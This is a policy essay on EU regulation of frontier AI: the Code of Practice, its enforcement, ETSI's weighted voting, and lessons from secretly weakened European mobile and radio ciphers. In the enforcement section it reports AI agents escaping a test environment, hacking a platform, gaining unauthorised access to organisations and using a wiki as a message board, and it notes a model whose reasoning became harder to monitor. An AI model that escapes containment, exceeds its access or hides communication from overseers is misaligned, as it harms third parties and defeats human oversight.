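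Commitment 8, on who is responsible for risk inside the company, is purely about process. It divides the work into overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that management, and giving the board independent assurance. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee risk and to give the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, concentrates on this division because it is the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. The study interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. An executive with no product to launch may well stop a bad release, and the AI Office can use the checklist to inspect companies,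 but a company could meet every item and still release a dangerous model.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the code leaves too many judgements to developers. One of her examples is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released despite reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The code lists less readable reasoning as something a company might report to the AI Office, but doesn't specify when reasoning becomes too unreadable.

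### The developers' access and the shorter list of risks

Developers had more contact with the chairs than other participants did. The European Commission invited developers to special workshops at each stage of drafting, as well as the meetings open to everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory, which also criticised JTC 21, and the German group LobbyControl argued in 2025 that this was privileged access and had helped to weaken the code.

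The European Commission had justified the workshops in advance by calling developers the "main addressees" of the code, and had promised all participants the minutes. For the last round it also offered workshops to member states, and the chairs planned to invite civil society groups and companies that build on the models. Consulting the companies that hold most of the technical knowledge is reasonable, and minutes are more than an outsider gets from JTC 21. Still, the Commission could have offered civil society the same workshops from the start.

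Between drafts, the Code weakened most clearly on discrimination. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess, and the third moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final text partly reversed this change. Companies must now look for five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and discrimination is one of the examples they must draw on. But it is still not among the four risks that always count as systemic.

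The chairs' statement acknowledges "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but does not discuss this change. They could reasonably defend it on legal grounds, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a fairly simple model can discriminate in hiring. The change therefore doesn't prove that lobbying worked. The risks most often associated with frontier AI, such as weapons and loss of control, remained on the compulsory list.

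### Who signed and what signing does

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others are smaller companies to which the safety chapter probably doesn't apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

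Companies that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the Act. The code creates no new legal duties, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, and is one way to meet the Act's existing ones. The Commission says that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a March 2025 analysis, adds that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account in enforcement. Signatories also have a regular forum with their regulator through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently.

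A presumption of conformity protects a company more than following the code does because, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, it shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose the AI Office thinks that a company tested its model too lightly for cyberattack skills. If the company had followed a harmonised standard covering such tests, the Office would have to prove that the company had still broken the law. A company that followed the code can offer this as evidence, but the code states that such evidence is not "conclusive". Companies may prefer the stronger protection, but the weaker kind has a safety advantage because the AI Office can still ask for more if the code turns out to be too lenient.

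### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine companies for misleading answers to a request for information (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

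According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. These questions closely follow the code. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

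Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the case as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

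Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that lawyers disagree about whether the Office's powers reach this far. One difficulty is that the incidents happened during testing, whereas the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market. Signatories accept in the code that they should manage risks during development too. But since the code adds nothing to the law, the Office probably can't enforce that promise if the Act doesn't cover development.

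The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are among its most measurable requirements. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesman would not say when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline that applied.

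By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and consulted experts on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, which the code describes only in general terms. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs had called for 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. The steps reported so far are questions, tests and a public warning that the Commission could recall models. No fines or orders to change a model have been reported.

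### No request yet for a standard

Article 40 of the Act calls for standardisation requests on general-purpose models "as applicable" and without undue delay, but the Commission had made none by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission decided to test the code first. Formal work on a standard to replace the code therefore hasn't started. If the Commission requested one in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for JTC 21's first standard, the standard would take legal effect in about June 2030.

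Waiting is sensible as long as the code leaves its main thresholds to each company, because a standard that copied them would grant a presumption of conformity based on criteria the companies wrote themselves. But the code needs revision in the meantime. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time in frontier AI. When the code came out, the chairs gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of the most advanced models, and 14 months later the EU was testing GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.

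## ETSI: companies as members, with weighted votes

AI developers can join ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, directly and vote. They had no vote on the Code of Practice, and in CEN and CENELEC they have to work through national standards bodies. ETSI, a non-profit association based in France, is best known for mobile phone standards such as GSM, whose encryption turned out to be weak. Its remit now covers information technology in general, and it has published a European standard on AI security.

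### What members pay and how many votes they get

Under the directives that ETSI (2026) brought into force on 1 September, any organisation established in the wider Europe, which here includes the UK, Turkey and Ukraine, can become a full member. Organisations from elsewhere can become associate members. Both kinds of member sit on committees and vote on most matters. A Californian AI company could therefore join as an associate, or its Irish subsidiary could join as a full member. Observers pay lower fees and may attend the general assembly, but they can't vote, join technical groups or see drafts.

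A larger company's fee and number of votes both depend on its worldwide turnover from information and communications technology. ETSI's *Contribution classes* page lists eleven classes, including these.

| Member | Yearly fee | Votes | Fee per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or non-profit users' association | €2,100 | 3 | €700 |
| Small or medium-sized company | €6,300 | 3 | €2,100 |
| Company with a turnover of €701 million to €1.35 billion | €48,900 | 10 | €4,890 |
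| Company with a turnover above €8 billion | €162,450 | 29 | about €5,600 |

Small members have a larger share of the votes than they would if votes were proportional to turnover. A company with sixty times the turnover of another may have only seven times its votes. The largest companies also pay eight times as much per vote as a university. But €162,450 is trivial for a company with €8 billion in sales, while €2,100 can be an obstacle for a charity.

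Governments pay and vote on a similar scale, based on gross domestic product. In a ballot of the whole membership, the German government has 29 votes, the same as one large manufacturer. A national standards body that joins as an ordinary member has three.

### A worked ballot

ETSI's members are supposed to seek consensus before voting. If they do vote, a text needs at least 71% of the weighted votes cast to pass, and abstentions don't count.

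| Voters | Number | Votes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest companies | 6 | 29 | 174 |
| Medium-sized companies in the €701 million class | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Small companies, universities and associations | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| All voters | 46 | | 364 |

If the 16 larger companies support the draft and the 30 small members oppose it, the draft passes with 274 votes, or 75%, although almost two thirds of the voters are against it. If four of the largest companies oppose it and the other 42 members support it, it gets 248 votes, or 68%, and fails.

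A company can't gain votes in ETSI by enrolling subsidiaries. ETSI treats members under common ownership as one corporate group with one weighted vote, and if several of them vote, only the last vote counts. Each additional member of the group pays €6,300. However, the additional members keep their own voting rights in 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile network standards.

Low turnout is a bigger weakness. The whole membership votes by correspondence, with no minimum turnout. If members cast fewer than 100 votes, one company with 29 votes can defeat the text alone. Turnout could easily be that low on a specialised subject such as tests for dangerous AI capabilities, where few telecoms companies have a view.

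ETSI has a safeguard against members from outside Europe blocking a draft. When a draft fails, ETSI counts the full members' votes separately and adopts the text for use within Europe if 71% of those votes are in favour. However, full membership depends on where a member is established, not who owns it, so the votes of an American or Chinese group's European subsidiary are included in the second count too.

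### Who votes on which document

ETSI uses this company ballot for only some of its documents. The main types that contain requirements differ in who approves them and how long approval takes. The times below run from the committee's approval to publication, assuming everyone uses the full time allowed and the text passes on the first vote.

| Document | Who approves it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Group Specification (GS) | The industry group that wrote it, under its own terms of reference | about 6 weeks |
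| Technical Specification (TS) | The technical committee that wrote it | about 6 weeks |
| ETSI Standard (ES) | All full and associate members, by weighted vote | about 4 months |
| European Standard (EN) | National standards bodies, by weighted national vote | about 4½ months |

A safety requirement for frontier AI belongs in an ETSI technical committee rather than an industry group. ETSI's directives say that industry groups should not deal with issues such as health, safety and the public interest, and forbid them to do work that the EU has requested. Four members are enough to propose an industry group, and outsiders can take part after signing an agreement, so it would otherwise be a convenient way for a few AI developers to write a specification together.

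The directives also call for committees to use Technical Specifications for emerging technologies until the content is stable. A committee could publish a test for frontier models this way and revise it without asking the wider membership or any national body. This is ETSI's main attraction for a field where tests go out of date within months, but it also leaves the decision to whoever sits on the committee. If the committee votes during a meeting, only members who are registered and present can vote, and there is no quorum.

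A European Standard has more authority because national bodies must adopt it, just as they must adopt CEN and CENELEC standards. Countries cast weighted votes on it, ranging from 29 votes for France, Germany, Italy and the UK to three for the smallest, and the threshold is again 71%. In 2026, ETSI shortened the combined public enquiry and vote to 84 days.

If that enquiry produces even one technical comment, ETSI ignores the result of the vote. The committee must discuss the comment, then revise the draft for a second vote, restart the procedure or abandon the work. A second vote on a draft with minor changes brings the total time to about eight months. ANEC and the other three subsidised organisations have no vote here either, but they may submit technical comments, and the organisation that made a comment has the final say on whether it is technical. The committee can still reject the substance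 of a comment, but a consumer group can force ETSI to reconsider a weak test before publication, which JTC 21's emergency rule does not guarantee.

### The 2022 reform

The EU became uneasy about letting companies decide on standards that support its laws. In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the European Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent the whole range of stakeholders. The complaint is correct on the current scale, which gives a large company nearly ten times the votes of a consumer association or a national standards body.

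The European Parliament and Council responded with *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), which has applied since 9 July 2023. It lets only the national standards bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) make the key decisions on work the Commission requests (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). At ETSI, these bodies now decide whether to accept a request, which projects to start in response and whether to adopt or withdraw the resulting standards.

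The regulation was aimed at foreign governments' standards bodies as well as companies. Agence Europe (2022) reported that foreign national bodies would no longer be able to hinder the European organisations' work. According to the recitals reproduced by EU Monitor, the broader reason is that decisions on requested standards should take account of the public interest and the Union's interests, policy objectives and values. The recitals also call for balanced representation of small firms and of environmental, social and consumer interests.

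If every EEA country on ETSI's list voted on a requested standard, there would be 333 votes. France, Germany and Italy together have 87 (26%), too few to block the standard, but adding the Netherlands would bring them to 100, just over 30%, which would be enough. A multinational that wanted to stop the standard would have to persuade several national bodies, as it would in CEN and CENELEC.

However, a national body can vote only if its government pays the country's ETSI contribution or the body itself pays a special fee. The regulation changes who takes the formal decisions, but ETSI's technical committees, where companies sit in their own name, still write the text. The national bodies then approve or reject it.

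### Why ETSI was not asked to write the AI Act's standards

The Commission made its AI request in May 2023, seven weeks before the new voting rules took effect. Its earlier complaint about corporate votes probably explains much of its choice to send the request to bodies in which only countries vote. It had reason to prefer such bodies because many of the companies with the most at stake in AI rules are American or Chinese, and because the request concerned fundamental rights as well as technical matters.

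There are also good arguments against leaving ETSI out. Legislators had already agreed on the reform when the request went out, so companies would not have had the final vote on the AI standards at ETSI. Leaving ETSI out didn't keep foreign companies out of the drafting, since they can still work through national committees. It did remove a body with long experience in security, which is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. When the Commission replaced the request in June 2025, almost two years after the reform took effect, it kept the work with CEN and CENELEC. By then JTC 21 had spent two years on it, and moving parts of it elsewhere would have caused more delay.

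The exclusion also shows how much power the Commission has over bodies that are formally private. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge compare the Commission's relations with CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and the international bodies. They argue that the Commission can influence standard-setting effectively through legal conditions, withdrawal of authority, funding and persuasion, but that doing so may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. For frontier safety, some of that influence is desirable, because a public authority should be able to take work away from a venue it considers captured. But the Commission could choose a venue for its nationality and get one with less expertise.

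### EN 304 223 and AI security

ETSI continued to work on AI without a request. Its main result is EN 304 223, a European Standard that sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. The standard began as a British government code of practice for AI security. The government consulted on a draft in May 2024 and published the final version in January 2025, intending to take it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI's committee on securing AI published an adapted version as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and ETSI announced the European Standard in January 2026.

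ETSI published the specification about three months after the final British code and the European Standard nine months later, 20 months after the first public draft. This is very fast for a formal standard. But civil servants had done much of the drafting and held a public consultation before ETSI took over, so the timeline shows how quickly ETSI can adopt a nearly finished text, not how long a committee would need to write a frontier safety test from scratch.

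The standard has 13 principles, which the earlier specification broke down into 72 more detailed provisions. They cover five stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Developers and operators have to assess threats, track their data and models, protect their infrastructure, check their suppliers, test security before release, issue updates, monitor the system's behaviour and dispose of data and models safely. The threats include poisoned training data and instructions hidden in web pages or documents that hijack a model when it reads them.

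These are mostly process requirements, and all of them serve security. Few of them apply if a model explains to a novice how to make a biological weapon while working as its developer intended, with nobody having tampered with it. EN 304 223 sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and has no test for loss of control.

EN 304 223 is still relevant to frontier AI, because someone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice is more demanding on preventing such theft, because the ETSI standard requires suitable protection without specifying what level of attack that protection must withstand. A frontier developer could use the standard as a checklist for ordinary security but would need something stricter for its most valuable models.

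EN 304 223 also has no special legal force under the AI Act. ETSI didn't write it in response to a request, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. Buyers can still put it in contracts, and governments can refer to it in guidance. ETSI lets anyone download its standards for free, which makes it easier for a small company to follow this one and for a researcher or journalist to criticise it.

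### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds on speed

For the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products and software, the Commission did include ETSI, sending its request for standards to all three European bodies in February 2025. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard was published on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 standards in preparation.

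CEN and CENELEC published it, not ETSI. The Commission's announcement links to their page on EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2, which set out general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of support. Standards for particular types of product, such as browsers, password managers and routers, are to build on these principles.

The first Cyber Resilience Act standard took 21 months from request to publication, against about 38 for JTC 21's first AI standard. CEN and CENELEC produced both, so their voting rules can't explain the difference. The more likely reasons are that security engineers have agreed for years on how to manage vulnerabilities, and that the Cyber Resilience Act was already final when the Commission made its request, whereas the AI Act was not. Neither reason depends on which body writes the standard. The AI Act is now in force, so a request for frontier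 AI standards would no longer have to wait for the law to be finished. But engineers have no similar agreement about frontier AI, and those at ETSI would have as much trouble as anyone else agreeing on a pass mark.

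## Weak ciphers in European mobile and radio standards

ETSI's record on encryption is a good test of whether it can adopt a safety requirement that powerful governments oppose. Four ciphers that went into European mobile and radio systems between the late 1980s and the late 1990s were weaker than they appeared. ETSI's committee of cryptographers, the Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE), designed three of them.

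A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and an eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so engineers quote key length as a measure of strength. Key length overstates the cipher's strength if the cipher makes no real use of some of the bits. The effective key length counts only the bits an eavesdropper has to search.

| Cipher | What it protected | Designed | Advertised key | Effective key | Public break |
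|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | GSM calls in Europe and allied countries | 1988–89 | 64 bits | 54 bits | 2000 |
| A5/2 | GSM calls elsewhere | 1992–93 | 64 bits | No agreed figure | 1999 |
| GEA-1 | Mobile internet on 2G phones | 1998 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 2011, with full details in 2021 |
| TEA1 | Radios of infrastructure operators and some police and military users | 1990s | 80 bits | 32 bits | 2023 |

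All four designs were secret, and manufacturers could see them only under a confidentiality agreement.

### A5/1 and A5/2

A5/1 encrypted the radio link between a GSM phone and the network. ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996) dates A5/1 to 1988–89. Its designers, whom the report doesn't name, made it for the network operators that had signed up to GSM at the time.

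Four engineers from the project later told the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten they had wanted a 128-bit key, according to The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014). One of them, Jan Arild Audestad of Norway's Telenor, recalled that the British asked for 48 bits and the West Germans resisted because they feared East German spying. The compromise was a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero, according to his account in Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*.

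By the early 1990s, operators in many other parts of the world wanted GSM. The operators' group expected trouble with national restrictions on exporting cryptography, so it asked SAGE for a second cipher, A5/2. SAGE began work in November 1992 and delivered the cipher on 31 March 1993. Under the group's policy, European countries and full members of COCOM, the West's Cold War export-control alliance, could use A5/1. Most others would get A5/2, and some embargoed countries might get GSM with its encryption permanently disabled. Future phones had to support both ciphers, so European handsets would also include A5/2.

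SAGE had to design a cipher that export authorities would approve and that made mobile calls no easier to tap than landline calls. Two organisations designed the cipher, A5/2, and five others evaluated it on a budget of about nine person-months. The evaluators reported finding nothing that could support a practical eavesdropping attack. Each SAGE member also consulted its national authority, and six authorities confirmed that the cipher was suitable.

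Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green presented a real-time break of A5/2 in 1999, six years after SAGE delivered it. Another team published one for A5/1 in 2000. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) cites both as cases in which secrecy let weak ciphers persist in public systems. SAGE did not publish its evaluation report, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators missed the weakness in A5/2 or knew about it.

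### GEA-1

GPRS, which brought mobile internet to GSM phones, needed its own cipher. Six organisations working through SAGE designed GEA-1 in early 1998, on a budget of 429 person-days. ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998) lists the design criteria: the cipher should be "generally exportable" under the restrictions then in force, as strong as those restrictions allowed, and able to last at least ten years. Four manufacturers saw a modified version before release, but only to judge its complexity and performance.

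Outsiders published the first full analysis 23 years later. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the design from an anonymous source and reported in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that GEA-1 gave only 40 bits of security, because its setup step lost 24 of the 64 bits. To test whether this could be an accident, they generated a million random alternatives to the relevant part of the design, and none lost more than 9 bits.

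Weak GPRS ciphers exposed early users of mobile internet, including owners of the first iPhone, which had no 3G. Few websites encrypted their own traffic in the early 2000s, so the network's cipher was often the only protection. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2022) add in *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* that some payment terminals still used GPRS.

Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette had broken GEA-1 on stage in 2011, without publishing the details, and ETSI banned it from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues then tested six models released between 2016 and 2018, from Apple, Samsung, Huawei and others, and every one still supported it. They cite a survey of 100 operators in which none still chose GEA-1. But phones that supported it were still at risk, because under some conditions an attacker could use GEA-1 to recover the key to an earlier conversation that a stronger cipher had protected.

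### TEA1

TETRA is a radio system for organisations that can't rely on ordinary mobile phones. ETSI standardised it in 1995, and most of the world's police forces use it, according to *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer, 2023). More than 120 countries have dedicated TETRA networks, according to the Critical Communications Review's *ETSI & TCCA Provide Statement on TETRA Security Algorithms Research Findings Publication* (2023).

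ETSI offered four ciphers for the TETRA radio standard. TEA2 was for European emergency services, and those elsewhere could get TEA3 if export authorities agreed. TEA1 and TEA4 were for general use, though TEA4 was rarely adopted. TEA1's users included operators of pipelines, railways and electricity grids, as well as some police and military forces outside Europe.

Meijer and colleagues, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, bought a Motorola radio and extracted the ciphers from it. They found that TEA1 took an 80-bit key and immediately compressed it to 32 bits, which cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 2^48, or about 281 trillion. The researchers' single graphics card could try every 32-bit key in about 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

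An eavesdropper who finds the short key can read recorded and live traffic, and can encrypt forged messages. The weakness existed for about 25 years before Midnight Blue made it public in July 2023. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already found the same flaw after obtaining TEA1 from an anonymous source, but didn't intend to publish it. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have A Backdoor Hidden In Encrypted Police And Military Radios* (2023) mentions a leaked 2006 US diplomatic cable that described exported TETRA encryption as under 40 bits. At least one government therefore seems to have known about the weakness while many of the radios' owners were unaware of it.

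### What caused the weakness

Export control is the best-documented cause of these weak ciphers. ETSI's reports list exportability as a requirement for A5/2 and GEA-1. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter asked Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, whether TEA1's reduced key was a condition of export. He agreed that it was and said the committee would have preferred the strongest possible key.

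Participants also confirm that governments took part in the design. Murgatroyd said some members of SAGE at the time were "members of government". ETSI (2023) said in a statement of 24 July that it had specified TETRA's security with national security agencies. Nobody has published what those agencies asked for.

There is less evidence that intelligence services demanded weak encryption, and it concerns only A5/1. Thomas Haug, one of GSM's main architects, said a British delegate told him that the British secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily. Haug gave this second-hand account about 25 years later, but three colleagues also remembered British resistance to the longer key. Computing also mentions a commercial motive, since phones with 128-bit encryption couldn't have been sold in communist countries.

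We can only infer that SAGE weakened GEA-1 on purpose, but the million trials and a written requirement that the cipher be exportable make the inference strong. Amzaleg and Dinur's *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* also describes the flaw as presumably intentional, but it summarises Beierle and colleagues and adds no new evidence. Why SAGE chose 40 bits is less certain. A 1998 French decree allowed ciphers to be used and imported without authorisation if an attacker needed no more than 2^40 attempts, which matches the 40 bits exactly. But the same decree exempted ordinary mobile phones whatever their key length, so French rules may not have been the reason.

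Nobody has shown that anyone exploited TEA1. Murgatroyd said he knew of no attacks on TETRA. Wouter Bokslag of Midnight Blue told Dark Reading that this meant little, because someone who only listens leaves no trace.

ETSI denies that TEA1 contained a "backdoor", saying that export rules set its strength. That explains why the key was short, but not why its true length was secret. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, a later analysis of the ciphers, points out that ETSI could have complied by openly using a 32-bit key. When asked why ETSI hadn't told users, Murgatroyd said the algorithms were private. An ETSI spokeswoman added that the manufacturers knew and could have advised their customers. But a manufacturer whose export licence covered only TEA1 had little reason to tell a pipeline company how weak the cipher was.

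Murgatroyd also suggested that 32 bits was probably enough 25 years ago, and that computers have doubled in power every 18 months since. But at that rate, the search would have been about 100,000 times slower 25 years earlier, taking two months on one machine or less than a day on a hundred. TEA1 could hardly have kept out a state even then, though it might have stopped a curious amateur.

Export rules, rather than secrecy alone, seem to have made the ciphers weak, and secrecy seems to have let the weakness last. GEA-2, SAGE's successor to GEA-1, was equally secret but followed about a year later, when export rules had eased. Beierle and colleagues found no deliberate flaw in it. On the same computers, they could break a GEA-1 session in 25 minutes, while breaking GEA-2 would have taken about four months and required knowing far more of the message. ETSI's *Terrestrial Trunked Radio and Critical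 Communications Evolution (TCCE) Activity Report 2023* likewise reports no known weakness in TEA2, the secret cipher for European emergency services.

Secrecy probably also discouraged people from examining the public parts of TETRA. Midnight Blue found a second critical flaw, in how the radios keep time, which affected all four ciphers. Outsiders could have worked it out from ETSI's published documents, but nobody had. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers put researchers off the whole system. They add that the confidentiality agreements hindered academics more than spies.

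According to Murgatroyd, even the committee responsible for TETRA learned of the reduced key only when SAGE handed over the finished ciphers. ETSI's weighted voting did not protect against this, because most members had no way to know what they were voting on.

### What ETSI repaired

The repair of the mobile ciphers began in 2002, when 3GPP agreed to publish every document on two replacements, A5/3 for calls and GEA-3 for GPRS. ETSI's *Specification of the 3GPP Confidentiality and Integrity Algorithms UEA2 & UIA2* (2006), a 40-page design and evaluation report for a set of 3G algorithms, is also public. SAGE, which had refused to release its evaluation of A5/2, produced this report, and outsiders could now check its work.

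Removing the old ciphers from phones took longer. GEA-1 remained in phones after ETSI banned it in 2013 because nobody was checking, and the industry's certification scheme added a test for it only in January 2021. After Beierle and colleagues reported their results, ETSI decided that future phones should not support GEA-2 either, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

TETRA took longer still. ETSI revised the standard in October 2022 and designed three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, but at first it kept these secret too. Murgatroyd told Zetter that governments had strongly recommended this. When she asked, he said that ETSI could publish the ciphers on its own authority and that he didn't know why it hadn't.

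A few months later, on 14 November, ETSI (2023) announced that its TETRA committee had reached full consensus to publish all the ciphers for the radio link, at a meeting attended by governments, operators, users and manufacturers. In Critical Communications Today's *ETSI reveals TETRA algorithms*, a spokesperson said that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s and that governments now widely relied on public ciphers. Governments had done so for years, but now outsiders had exposed TEA1, and by August 2023 Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) was hosting source code for three of the old ciphers. The decision was still a real concession, because it also covered the new ciphers, which nobody had extracted. ETSI published the specifications in 2024, including *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms specification; Part 3* (2024).

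Publication has already allowed critics to examine the ciphers. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points to parallels with TEA1's shortened key in TEA4 and in TEA7, one of the replacement ciphers. Publishing a document also doesn't fix the radios already in use. Owners of TEA1 radios have to update or replace every device on a network, and they have no secure way to run old and new ciphers side by side during the change.

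Both ETSI and Midnight Blue had also suggested end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message scrambled from one radio to the other. Midnight Blue had warned that it couldn't vouch for the products on sale, and in 2025 it extracted one of these products from a Sepura radio. The researchers' summary for the WHY2025 (2025) hacker conference describes a variant that cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits, and a way to inject false voice traffic. According to press reports quoted by Schneier (2025) in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, it isn't clear who uses this variant or whether they know about the weakness.

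ETSI's 2023 decision didn't cover this layer, which an industry association, the TCCA, designed and ETSI only recommended. In heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, Murgatroyd replied that suppliers and customers choose the algorithm between them, that ETSI doesn't know which key lengths they use, and that export rules still apply. All of this may be correct, but it leaves the user of a Sepura radio in roughly the same position as a TEA1 user in 1998. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* reports that Midnight Blue also found that a patch for the 2023 timekeeping flaw didn't work.

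### TLS 1.3 and the enterprise variant

Supporters of a weaker standard can also take a rejected proposal to another body, as happened in a dispute over web encryption. The TLS protocol protects traffic between browsers and websites. The IETF, an open group of engineers that maintains many internet protocols, finished TLS 1.3 in 2018. This version removed the methods in which a server sets up every connection with the same long-lived key. Each connection now normally uses a fresh key, so a thief who later steals the server's long-lived key can't read old traffic.

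Some large organisations had relied on the old methods to decrypt traffic inside their own data centres, which they did to find faults, detect attacks and satisfy regulators. BITS, a financial industry group, wanted an option that would let them continue. The IETF debated the idea for more than a year and found no consensus even to start work, as one IETF participant recalled in the mailing list thread *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*. According to the digital rights group EFF, BITS then took the proposal to ETSI.

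ETSI's cybersecurity committee published "enterprise TLS", or eTLS, in October 2018. ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2018) presents it as a variant of TLS 1.3 that differs mainly in that the server goes back to reusing a key. ETSI (2018) described it in a press release as "created by industry, for industry".

The IETF (2017) had already objected to the TLS name on related ETSI work, and it now wrote again. It could not stop ETSI from publishing a specification, but it controlled the name. ETSI gave way on the name and called the protocol Enterprise Transport Security in the later edition.

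eTLS is less troubling than TEA1 in one respect, because ETSI described the weaker design openly and anyone could criticise it. A bank also has a legitimate interest in inspecting its own servers. But the bank's customers lose protection too, and EFF notes that eTLS needs no change to their software and looks just like the secure version. ETSI could publish eTLS without a wider ballot because it was a Technical Specification. EFF reports that ETSI also asked NIST to delay its guidance on TLS 1.3 and recommend eTLS instead.

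A frontier AI developer that loses an argument in one standards body can try several others. California's SB 53 makes this easy because it doesn't name a standard. A regulator can prevent this by naming the standard it will accept. Otherwise, strict standards bodies may lose members to more lenient ones.

### What carries over to frontier AI

TEA1's key was 80 bits long, but buyers could learn almost nothing about the cipher's strength from that number. AI test figures can mislead in the same way. A developer might report 20 working days of testing for biological risks when its testers had spent most of that time on easy questions. Someone independent has to check what the testers did, and SAGE's experience suggests that evaluators who report only to the designers are not enough.

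Governments are in a similar position with AI. Security agencies have expertise that an AI standards committee would need, as they did in SAGE, but they may also want to use the most capable models themselves. This could give them reasons to keep a limit loose or a test result quiet. Excluding them would deprive the committee of much of its knowledge of real threats. It would be better to record their requests, so that the other members at least know why a requirement is weak.

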